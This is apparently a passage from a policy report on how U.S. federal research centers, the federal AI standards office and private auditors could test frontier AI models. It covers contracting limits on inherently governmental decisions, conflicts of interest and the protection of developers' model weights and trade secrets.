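The rules for contractors are looser. LawAI notes that federal ethics rules generally don't apply to independent contractors in the same way as to federal employees, and an FFRDC's researchers are the contractor's employees. A center could therefore hire someone who still held shares in an AI company and assign them to other companies' models or to basic research. CAISI could try the same approach, but it has fewer staff to move between projects, and they are subject to criminal conflict-of-interest law.

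An evaluator who owns $2 million of a developer's stock has the same reason to go easy on that developer at MITRE as at NIST. A sponsor that wanted credible results would probably set its own limits on shareholdings in the agreement, and stricter limits would reduce the center's recruiting advantage. To keep some of that advantage, the sponsor could give researchers more time to sell, or let them keep shares in companies whose products they would never test.

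### How much of the gap a center closes

An engineer earning $500,000 at an AI company would give up about $303,000 a year to work at CAISSI on the maximum salary. A center paying $300,000 would close about a third of that gap. CAISSI could close almost a fifth of it without changing its legal form, by paying bonuses that bring total pay up to the $253,100 ceiling. On those figures, a center would pay each researcher about $47,000 a year more than a well-funded CAISSI could.

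A better-funded center could legally match the median engineer's pay, but it would still pay less than the best-paid senior researchers earn. Most of those researchers would have to accept a large pay cut wherever the government put the work.

A center would gain more from its freedom to hire noncitizens and to make offers outside the federal hiring system, provided its sponsor had already funded the posts. It might also attract shareholders whom CAISI can't use. If Congress gave CAISI the money to resume hiring, Commerce could get many of the same benefits sooner for a team of 20 or 30 specialists by using bonuses, critical position pay and IPA exchanges.

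## What a contractor-run center may decide

Even if the center hired better researchers than CAISI, they would still be contractors, and federal rules bar contractors from making certain decisions for the government. The center could test a model and recommend stopping its release, but a federal official would have to decide whether to stop it. In practice, this limit matters only if the official knows enough to disagree with the center.

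### The rule

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers using discretion in applying the government's authority and making value judgments in its decisions. It includes binding the United States by contract, regulation or order, and significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons. It doesn't normally include gathering information for officials or advising them, which is most of what an AI testing center would do.

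Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) turns this into a ban on contracts for such work. Its *7.503 Policy* (2026) gives 20 examples, including determining agency policy, approving licensing actions and inspections, and collecting fines. The rewritten Part 7 in *FAR Overhaul* keeps all 20 with small changes in wording. The FAR Council has since proposed making the rewritten part permanent, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

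Before an agency buys services, an official must state in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The Commerce Department's rule, *1307.503 Policy* in the Federal Acquisition Regulations System, requires that statement with every request to buy services. A Commerce official would therefore have to sign one before the department could order tests from a center.

The most detailed guidance is the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The office is part of the White House budget office. Congress had asked for a single definition, and the procurement office kept the one from 1998 but added two tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014). Work that meets either test is inherently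 governmental:

- **Nature of the function.** The work uses the sovereign powers of the United States, as arresting someone does.
- **Exercise of discretion.** The person doing the work can commit the government to one course of action over another. A contractor may still use some discretion if existing rules set the range of acceptable choices and officials oversee those choices, with final approval where necessary.

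The letter originally addressed only civilian agencies, but the Office of Federal Procurement Policy corrected it in 2012 to cover all executive departments. That includes the Defense Department, which sponsors the four centers that Liu proposed as assessors. The letter creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, but White House budget officials can change an agency's decision about whether a task is inherently governmental.

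### Work "closely associated" with governing

The letter places tasks "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions between reserved work and ordinary contracting. Examples include analyzing policy options, helping to develop regulations and providing inspection services. An agency must consider using its own employees for these tasks, and if it uses contractors, it must supervise them more closely than usual.

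This category also includes any work that might give a contractor access to confidential business information, unless a separate program for classified contracts covers it. Almost all unclassified tests of unreleased commercial models, even routine ones, would therefore be included.

Such work is normal for FFRDCs. MITRE's general counsel says they perform work closely associated with inherently governmental functions, and the letter specifically allows this with proper oversight. While the procurement office was drafting it, about 30,000 people sent a form letter asking the office to treat closely associated work as inherently governmental. The office refused, partly because the change could have kept agencies from using FFRDCs.

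### Which parts of AI testing a center could do

Neither the regulation nor the letter mentions AI testing. The table below applies their general rules to the main steps in a testing program.

| Task | May a center do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a test | Yes | Contractors may choose techniques and decide which research approaches to explore |
| Running a test | Yes, under close supervision | Contractors may provide inspection services and decide how often to test |
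| Setting the danger threshold | It may only advise | How much risk to accept is a question of agency policy |
| Interpreting a result | Yes, as a scientific finding | Contractors may find facts, but officials must make any binding decision based on them |
| Recommending action | Yes | The definition normally excludes advice, as long as officials can reject it |
| Designating a covered frontier model | It may only advise | Designation applies the government's authority to a particular company's model |
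| Demanding documents | No, though it may ask for them | A compulsory demand is a government order to a private company |
| Fining a developer | No, though it may supply evidence | A fine takes private property, and the FAR reserves control of fines for officials |
| Blocking a release | It may only advise | Blocking is a government order with large effects on a company's property |

The line between designing a test and setting its threshold is less clear than the table suggests. Suppose an official decides that a model is dangerous if it completes half the tasks in a hacking test. If the center chooses the tasks, it can make that threshold easy or hard to reach. To have real control, the official would have to approve the tasks and the threshold together. The center could help by showing which existing models would reach each possible threshold and how often the test would be wrong.

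Officials could reduce the center's discretion over results by writing rules in advance for what each score means and what consequence follows from it. The center would then only report the score. This would work best for tests with clear outcomes, such as whether a model can break into a particular network. Liu's plan includes an "undetermined" rating, and an official would still have to decide what to do about a model that received it.

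Rules would be harder to write in advance for tests of deception or loss of control, because testers may see behavior that nobody expected. Under the letter, guarding a volatile place may be inherently governmental if an official cannot anticipate what might happen and specify acceptable conduct for the guards. By analogy, federal employees should be more involved in interpreting less mature tests, although those are also the tests for which the government most needs outside scientists.

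S. 2938, the Senate bill for mandatory testing at the Energy Department, would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request. Staff at a national laboratory could draft the request and analyze what arrived, but a federal employee should issue it. The department would therefore need an office of federal employees with enough technical knowledge to decide what to ask for.

### When the advice is the decision

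Suppose a center reports that a model is too dangerous to release, and the developer replies that the test was badly designed. If the responsible agency has no experts of its own, its official has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting the report. The official will probably accept it, since few people want to release a model that experts have called dangerous. In that case the center has effectively made the decision, even though the official signs the order.

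The Office of Federal Procurement Policy holds that officials who approve a contractor's work must be able to judge it independently and consider alternatives. It says that if they depend completely on the contractor's superior knowledge, their approval is a "rubber stamp," the contractor has preempted their decision, and the agency should not have given it the work.

Agencies must also consider whether time pressure would prevent real review. If it would, the letter warns that using federal employees may be the only way to keep control. Executive Order 14409 caps access at 30 days, which leaves little time to question a center's findings or repeat a disputed test.

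The policy researcher Helen Toner has suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that steps such as government approval would otherwise face heavy time pressure and could easily be rushed. Quarterly assessments would suit a center with permanent staff and would give officials more time to check its work.

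For closely associated work, the letter requires agencies to:

- set ranges of acceptable decisions in the contract, and arrange in advance how officials will review and, if necessary, approve the contractor's choices;
- assign enough qualified federal employees to supervise the work;
- avoid supervising so closely that contractor staff become, in effect, government employees;
- identify contractors and their work products wherever people might mistake them for the government's;
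- avoid or reduce conflicts of interest.

The limit on close supervision makes it harder to compensate for a weak federal team. Unless a statute allows them, the FAR generally forbids "personal services" contracts, under which officials direct contractor staff as if they were employees. The letter instructs agencies not to contract out a task they could control only by supervising it that closely.

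The letter sets no ratio of federal employees to contractors. The right balance depends on the complexity of the work, the risk and the expertise the agency already has. If a contractor defaults on a task critical to the agency's mission, the agency must be able to continue the work with its own staff, another contractor or both. A center's sponsor would therefore need at least a basic testing capability outside the center. NIST ran into problems when the contract for its vulnerability database lapsed without a replacement.

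Keeping decisions inside government, however, doesn't guarantee better ones, because senior officials depend on specialists whoever employs them. A commerce secretary may be no more able to question CAISSI's scientists than a center's. The procurement office bases the rule on accountability, because officials answer to the president and must follow laws on the conduct of federal employees. Contractors may be beyond those controls and may have motives besides the public interest.

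### Why CAISSI would have to stay

As Gallo notes, a sponsor must be able to evaluate its center's work. For AI testing, it needs staff who can read the center's test logs, repeat some of its experiments and explain to an official why a result might be wrong. At Commerce, CAISSI is the obvious place for them.

A center also could not take over some of CAISI's present work. The letter gives officially representing the United States in an intergovernmental body as an example of an inherently governmental function. Federal employees would also have to sign the government's agreements with developers, set its testing priorities and approve the center's contracts. A center could support all of these tasks.

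A center therefore can't fully solve CAISSI's recruitment problem. It could hire most of the testers, but the government would still need a smaller group of experts willing to work for federal pay. These jobs may be hard to fill, since reviewing someone else's experiments is usually less attractive than designing them.

Subpart 7.5 does not apply to services that an agency obtains by appointing people to its staff. An outside researcher with a temporary federal appointment could therefore, in principle, make decisions that the same researcher could not make as a center employee. For a small number of senior reviewers, such appointments may be more useful than a new contract.

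### What FedRAMP shows

FedRAMP, the cloud-approval program on which Liu modeled the plan for defense centers, separates testing from approval. A cloud company typically hires an accredited outside assessor, which checks the service against published security requirements and writes a report for the official who decides whether to approve it.

In the proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and money, but considers both manageable because the defense centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The government would pay the assessors, making them more independent of developers than assessors usually are under FedRAMP.

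FedRAMP shows that officials can rely on outside tests while still making the decision themselves, but its assessors have an easier job. They mostly check known requirements, such as whether a service encrypts its data. An AI assessor may have to invent the test and then argue about what the result means. Many agencies also have staff who understand cloud security, but few have anyone who can judge a test for dangerous model behavior.

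Blocking an AI model also has larger consequences than refusing a cloud service for government use. The company can still sell a refused cloud service to everyone else, but an official who blocks a model stops the developer from selling it at all. The developer therefore has far more reason to challenge the decision, and the government would need evidence that could hold up in court and officials who could defend it.

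### Plans to let the government block models

Several plans from 2026 would give the government clearer power to stop a dangerous model. They assign testing to different organizations, but none described here would let a contractor make the final decision.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government stop or discourage companies from releasing a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep developers from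 choosing the most lenient.

An FFRDC would be a natural evaluator under that plan because it cannot depend on developers for income. For the same reason, a developer probably couldn't hire one directly. A federal agency would have to assign the center to the developer and pay for the work.

OpenAI's June blueprint is weaker. It would require CAISSI to evaluate models before release, but CAISSI could not block them, and a developer could release a model without the evaluation if CAISSI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISSI's capacity to keep up. A center could add that capacity. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

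In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

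Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would need a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the court would defer to neither. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim objects that this would make dangerous models very hard to stop. After such criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

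A center could be especially useful under that bill, because Commerce would need its own evidence and might need it within days. The center's researchers could test the model and probably testify as expert witnesses. Government lawyers would have to bring the case, because the policy letter allows only federal employees to represent the government in court unless a statute expressly provides otherwise.

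The FRONTIER Act would instead have a Commerce official license private auditors. A center could examine license applicants and repeat some of the auditors' tests, but a federal official would have to approve each license. This would be a smaller job than testing every model, but it would still require strong researchers because they would be checking other experts' work.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The government could block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

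A center could supply the embedded evaluators. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's. They would see much confidential information, and company staff might mistake them for government officials, so their work would need all the safeguards for closely associated functions.

An embedded evaluator who worked for a center could not order an AI company to stop training. Before an emergency, officials could write an order that would take effect if the evaluator reported a specified test result. If the evaluator saw something the order didn't cover, an official would have to decide quickly, with advice from federal experts who already knew the model. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would give those experts time to learn about the model.

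## Conflicts of interest in testing commercial AI

An official who relies on a center's findings needs some assurance that the center has no reason to slant them. Federal contracting rules address this problem as organizational conflicts of interest. Lawyers sort these conflicts into three kinds, which Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* traces to case law. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule proposed in the Federal Register that January, would add all three to the regulation. The examples from AI testing below are hypothetical.

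| Conflict | How it arises | Example in AI testing | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules | A contractor shapes the requirements or selection criteria for a later government contract that it or an affiliate could win | A center writes the benchmark an agency will use to buy an AI model, and the center's operator has a subsidiary that sells one | Bar the operator and its affiliates from the later contract for a fixed time |
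| Impaired objectivity | A contractor has financial or other interests that give it a reason to be less than impartial | A center tests a model whose developer pays for research at the center's parent university | Give the work to someone else, separate the people involved, or accept the risk |
| Unequal access to information | A contractor learns something nonpublic through government work that rival bidders don't know | A center's staff see an agency's unpublished plans to buy AI testing, and the operator uses them in its bid | Build a firewall, or give every bidder the information |

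Impaired objectivity matters most for AI testing because it can make a dangerous model look safe, while the other two conflicts mainly harm rival bidders. But under the proposed rule, it is the only kind of conflict that a contracting officer could accept, if the benefits of using that contractor outweighed the risk and the agency could manage any remaining risk. A Commerce official could therefore conclude that a university with AI company funding was still the best available operator.

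### The rules now in force

Congress ordered new conflict-of-interest rules in 2022, after a public outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. The January 2025 proposal responded to that order. The FAR Council left the proposed rule out of its September 2025 overhaul of the FAR part on business ethics, saying it would handle the rule separately, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025). The government's regulatory agenda that month still listed the rule as unfinished.

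The older rules therefore still apply. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) covers nonprofits as well as companies. Its two underlying principles are that a contractor should not have conflicting roles that might bias its judgment and should not gain an unfair competitive advantage. In one example close to AI testing, a contractor that helps a regulator process license applications should not advise any of the applicants during that work or for a reasonable period afterward. If Congress required licenses for advanced models, a center that helped review the applications would be in the same position.

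Most of the subpart, however, concerns purchasing. Its rule on evaluation services covers contractors that evaluate offers to sell to the government, and a frontier model that no agency is buying isn't such an offer. Only the general principles would clearly apply to a safety test, and an agency head can waive the subpart's rules in writing. A sponsor that wanted firm protection would have to write it into the sponsoring agreement.

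### What an FFRDC adds

Under the FAR, officials are to avoid, neutralize or mitigate significant conflicts of interest among ordinary contractors. An FFRDC must be free of conflicts altogether. It must also disclose its affairs to its sponsor, refrain from competing with private firms and stay separate from any parent organization.

The ban on competing doesn't cover a center's parent organization, and critics have accused these operators of exploiting that gap. John Weiler, who led a group called the IT Acquisition Advisory Council, told Federal News Network that MITRE had done research for agencies and then bid on the work of putting it into practice. An AI center could easily prompt the same accusation if its operator also sold AI testing to companies.

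GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) is the best-known evidence that centers manage conflicts of interest well. It reviewed the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers and found that all five had written policies on conflicts that followed the department's rules. But the existence of a policy doesn't show whether researchers disclosed their conflicts or whether anyone softened a conclusion. The review also left out the centers most likely to test AI, including all four that Liu proposed as assessors.

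Officials may fail to apply even a good conflict-of-interest policy. In the mid-1990s, the Defense Department's centers all had conflict policies of some kind, but contracting officers did not thoroughly consider possible conflicts in the work they assigned. In 1996, GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* listed the department's safeguards for objectivity among four issues that still needed attention.

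Evidence about conduct is scarcer. GAO later reviewed a pilot program that gave defense centers access to contractors' sensitive data. Of the 33 projects enrolled by September 2019, 11 had left the program because researchers found they didn't need the data they had requested. That is mildly reassuring, since they gave up access they could have kept. It also suggests that researchers tend to ask for too much at first, so an AI center should have to justify each request for a developer's secrets.

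### A university with AI company funding

Universities run some of the most relevant centers, and many of these universities take money from AI developers. In March 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing and model access to a group of about 15 institutions through a program called NextGenAI. The group included MIT, which runs Lincoln Laboratory. That same year, Anthropic pledged $1 million over three years to a student hacking competition at Carnegie Mellon, which runs the Software Engineering Institute.

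Liu argues in a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists that FFRDCs "hold no stake" in which models the government designates as covered frontier models, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. This describes the centers fairly, but it is less accurate for the universities that own them.

An equal share of OpenAI's $50 million would be about $3.3 million per institution, which is small next to the Defense Department's latest contract for the Software Engineering Institute, worth up to $1.5 billion. A university would be foolish to risk such a contract to please a donor. But individual professors may depend heavily on a company for computing or early access to models, and a center may want those same professors as advisers.

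Separation helps only if it extends to the people in charge. GAO's *Defense Research and Development*, which reviewed the centers' boards in fiscal 1993, found that MIT's provost appointed the trustees of Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's provost appointed those of the Software Engineering Institute. A provost oversees all of a university's research, including any funded by AI companies. A sponsor could ask the university to disclose all money from developers and to keep officials who negotiate with those companies out of the center's management. It could also require that some trustees come from outside the university.

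### A nonprofit whose donors own AI shares

A nonprofit operator that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on donors who own shares in one. Many early investors in Anthropic care about AI safety and also fund organizations that work on it. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND, which runs several FFRDCs, had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Nothing public suggests that the grants changed RAND's findings, but a rival whose model failed a RAND test could cite them as a reason to doubt the result.

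A donor with Anthropic shares could benefit from a good result for Anthropic or a bad result for OpenAI, so barring the center from testing Anthropic's models would still leave a conflict when it tests OpenAI's.

The contracting rules are poorly suited to donors because they focus on the interests of the contractor and its affiliates, and a donor is usually neither. The January 2025 proposal describes "undue influence" through financial support, but only in an example about foreign entities. A sponsor could address this by requiring the operator to disclose large donors' holdings in AI companies and by paying the center's full costs so that it needed no donations. Paying full costs would be expensive if the center relied on gifts to raise salaries above what it could charge the government.

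### A national laboratory that works with developers

The national laboratories have the closest ties to AI companies. OpenAI and Los Alamos began working together in July 2024 to study how scientists could safely use AI models in biology laboratories. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for researchers there and at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 staff that summer. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to work on the Genesis Mission.

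Buying from a developer creates a milder conflict of interest than taking its money, because the laboratory can choose another supplier. But managers who have moved thousands of scientists onto a model will be reluctant to announce that it is unsafe. They may also worry that they would lose early access to the next version if they published a harsh report.

Joint work on safeguards creates a harder problem. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and several laboratories on a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The laboratories were obvious partners because few other organizations have the knowledge or may legally use it. But if the same staff later tested whether Claude's nuclear safeguards worked, they would be evaluating their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman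 CEO*, similarly argues that private auditors' objectivity deserves scrutiny if they helped design the controls they review.

The safeguards the partners have described mostly concern security. OpenAI, for example, said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on how the laboratories used its model. The partners said little in their announcements about separating the laboratory staff who use or improve a model from those who might test it. A sponsor could require that separation. For example, Livermore's staff could test a safeguard that Los Alamos had helped build, or the other way around, although both laboratories would still share a parent department.

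### Staff who come from AI companies, or leave for them

The same problem arises with individuals. A center would want people who had worked at AI companies, since they know how developers build and test models. Some would feel loyal to a former employer, and others might hold a grudge. Many would also expect to return to industry, which gives them a reason not to make enemies there. Some might also still own shares in AI companies.

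The FAR requires some contractors to collect disclosures of employees' interests, keep employees off tasks where they have a conflict, forbid them to use nonpublic information for personal gain, and have them sign nondisclosure agreements. But the overhauled text, as Schwabe quotes it, covers employees who perform "acquisition functions", meaning work that helps the government buy things. A center that tested models for a purchasing agency would probably have to comply, but one that tested unreleased models for dangerous capabilities might not.

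GAO noticed a similar gap in 2008. It recommended that the Departments of Homeland Security and of Health and Human Services extend their personal conflict policies to FFRDC employees who could influence research findings or agency decisions. An AI center's sponsor should cover such employees from the start.

The criminal law on financial conflicts also applies to civil servants who work on matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating for a job. A contractor's staff are generally exempt, so a tester at a center could evaluate a developer's model while interviewing for a job with that developer, unless the contract or the center's policy forbade it.

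A center could bar new employees from testing a former employer's models for two years, and require anyone who starts job talks with a developer to stop working on its models immediately. These rules would exclude few testers from any one evaluation. If 20 of a center's 50 testers had come from five developers in equal numbers, only four would be unavailable for any one developer's model. Stopping employees from joining a developer after they leave the center would be much harder, because California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar people from taking a new job.

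### Evaluators whom developers choose and pay

Private auditing, the main alternative in Congress, starts with a worse conflict of interest than any of these. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, describes how outside testing works when developers arrange it. Assessors may repeat a developer's own tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides which of these it wants, when the testing takes place, and how deep it goes.

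Such tests are still useful. The forum reports that when outsiders repeat a developer's evaluations, they often find subtle but important problems, such as coding errors or results that change with small differences in wording. A developer that wants to know whether its model is safe will pay for this checking. The conflict of interest matters when the developer would rather not know, because it can hire someone else next time or leave the question out of the contract.

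The White House accord of September 29, 2026 does little about these conflicts of interest. Six AI companies signed the voluntary accord, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to set up internal controls, have outsiders assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. Desai complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism seems right.

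### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes keeping private auditors but removing developers' power to choose among them. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and oversee their work. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to them.

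Having the clearinghouse assign auditors removes the most damaging conflict of interest, because an auditor who expects the next job to come from the clearinghouse has little reason to please the developer it is auditing. However, the money would still come from the industry, and because participation is optional, developers could threaten to leave if audits became too strict. The clearinghouse would also need enough auditors to choose from, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can do such work rigorously.

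Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a variation on the same idea, a pooled fund. An independent nonprofit would run it, partly to avoid the antitrust questions that arise when competitors pool money. The plan would also set minimum qualifications for assessors, including a record of trying to break AI systems and good internal security.

In all of these plans, as with an FFRDC, someone other than the developer picks the tester. An FFRDC would also replace industry money with a federal appropriation, but it would rely on a single organization, while a clearinghouse could use many. The two could also work together, with the clearinghouse no longer assigning work to auditors whose results a center couldn't reproduce.

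### CAISSI and company-made benchmarks

CAISSI is a federal office with no parent university, donors or commercial affiliates, so most of the FFRDC's special terms would only bring a contractor up to a standard that CAISSI already meets. But CAISSI depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and it gets some of its tests from a company with its own interests.

In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and they test how much a model helps a novice and whether its safeguards respond sensibly. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous.

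Scale has a conflict of interest. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025, and Scale built its business on supplying training data to AI developers. Scale also hopes for more government work, and its head of policy told FedScoop that it could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields. The test questions are kept private so that models can't learn the answers in advance, but this doesn't address Scale's interest in how Meta's models perform.

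The partnership is a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, which is not legally a purchase, so the FAR's conflict rules don't cover it. They would cover the contract for an FFRDC, so a center would start with better protection against conflicts than CAISSI has now. CAISSI could close the gap by requiring partners to disclose their owners and customers, and by having its own staff score the models in which a partner has an interest.

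| Who tests | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Main remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Auditor assigned by a clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | Developers can opt out |
| FFRDC | The sponsor | The sponsor | The parent organization's funders and partners |
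| CAISSI | The government | The government | Reliance on developers' goodwill and a partner's benchmarks |

### Dependence on one sponsor

A skeptic could reply that a center with one sponsor would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor afraid of losing a client, because the sponsor would be its only client. The Federation's clearinghouse proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, which adds to this worry. Outside oversight of sponsors can also be limited. GAO found that the Defense Department office that oversees the department's centers received a comprehensive review of each center at least every five years, but had no guaranteed access to the data that sponsors collected every year.

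Dependence on developers would distort results differently from dependence on a government agency. A developer always wants its own model to pass. An agency usually has no stake in a particular company, though it may want all American models to look good, or one company to look bad after a quarrel with the White House. This political pressure is a serious risk, but CAISSI would face it at least as directly, so it is a weak reason to prefer CAISSI to a center. It is a better reason to have private organizations keep doing some of the testing as a check on both.

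As a simple remedy, the January 2025 proposal suggests getting advice from more than one contractor. Commerce could ask a center with a different sponsor, such as Lincoln Laboratory, to repeat a disputed test without seeing the first result. This would cost more and take longer, so Commerce would have to save it for results that could block or delay a release.

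## Protecting developers' model weights and trade secrets

A developer that trusts a tester to be fair may still worry about leaks. The harm a leak could do depends mostly on what the tester can access. A tester who only types in questions and reads the answers learns little more than a customer would, but if the tester holds a copy of the model weights, anyone who steals that copy has the whole model.

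### What testers need to see

Researchers sort access to a model into three levels. With "black-box" access, testers see only the model's outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some internal signals, and "white-box" access lets testers study all of the model's internal workings and retrain it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the benefits and risks of each level, and treats access to a developer's internal records separately.

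| What the tester gets | What it adds to the test | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access through an interface | Shows how the model and its safeguards behave together | Early news of an unreleased model's abilities |
| A version with safeguards off | Shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Dangerous help for whoever gets the login, until the developer cuts it off |
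| Internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Gives more precise results and may expose hidden abilities | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Internal records, such as training details and the developer's own test results | Helps testers interpret results and find gaps in the developer's tests | Methods that rivals could copy and weaknesses that attackers could use |
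| The weights | Allows testers to retrain the model and examine it fully | The model itself, permanently |

A government tester usually needs at least a version of the model with its safeguards off. Otherwise the tester may conclude that the model can't help design a weapon when the safeguards merely blocked its answer.

Know-how is harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable training technique in a brief conversation or pick it up from a screen. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators who work with several companies could inadvertently carry such knowledge from one company to another. The ban on FFRDCs competing with private firms would stop a center from using what it learned to build a rival product, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from using that knowledge in a later job.

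Evaluators don't always need a copy of the weights to look inside a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer can let them run some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface without giving them the weights. This weakens the case for moving weights to a government building, at least for tests the interface can support.

### Criminal penalties for leaks

Civil servants and FFRDC staff don't face the same criminal penalties. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The act, section 1905 in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, also covers a few outsiders, such as people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency and company employees on a formal exchange at an agency, but not contractors' staff in general. The U.S. Department of Justice's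 *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, lists the defendant's status as a federal officer or employee as something the government must prove.

Congress has written broader laws on leaks. A section on secret crop information, in the same chapter as the Trade Secrets Act, covers anyone "acting for or on behalf of" the United States and carries up to ten years in prison. A contractor could therefore go to prison for leaking a government crop forecast, but would not violate the Trade Secrets Act by leaking an AI developer's training methods.

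Anyone who steals a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, whether a civil servant or a contractor, can face up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. The gap therefore mainly concerns leaks without a commercial motive, such as telling a reporter how a developer trained its model. The gap also disappears when a center lends a researcher to CAISSI under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, because that law treats borrowed staff as federal employees under the Trade Secrets Act.

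If Congress founded the center by statute, it could extend the Trade Secrets Act to the center's staff with one sentence, but if Commerce founded it by contract, it would have to rely on nondisclosure terms. When a contractor advising the government sees other companies' proprietary information, federal contracting rules already require it to agree with those companies to protect that information. A developer could sue a center that broke such an agreement, though a court award would not recover stolen weights. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies have no right to sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself.

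Nondisclosure terms protect a company only if officials put them in the contract and check that people follow them. GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020) examined a pilot program that gave defense centers easier access to contractors' sensitive data. The program was meant to spare the centers from asking hundreds of contractors for permission, according to MeriTalk. The Defense Department had written rules to protect the data, but GAO found that the department left some details out of its agreements with the centers. Some centers also skipped the annual certification of researchers' financial disclosure forms. An AI center would deal with only a handful of frontier developers, so it could negotiate with each one and wouldn't need such a program.

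### Public records and research agreements

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, including records about AI tests. An exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. The exemption clearly covers a developer's design documents, but is less certain to cover a test report, because the government produced it.

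A Cooperative Research and Development Agreement helps with that problem. The law behind these agreements protects secrets that a company brings to the work, and lets the agency withhold for up to five years any results that would count as trade secrets. CAISSI and the national laboratories can both sign them. The Federation of American Scientists would go further and give CAISSI its own FOIA exemption for sensitive commercial information.

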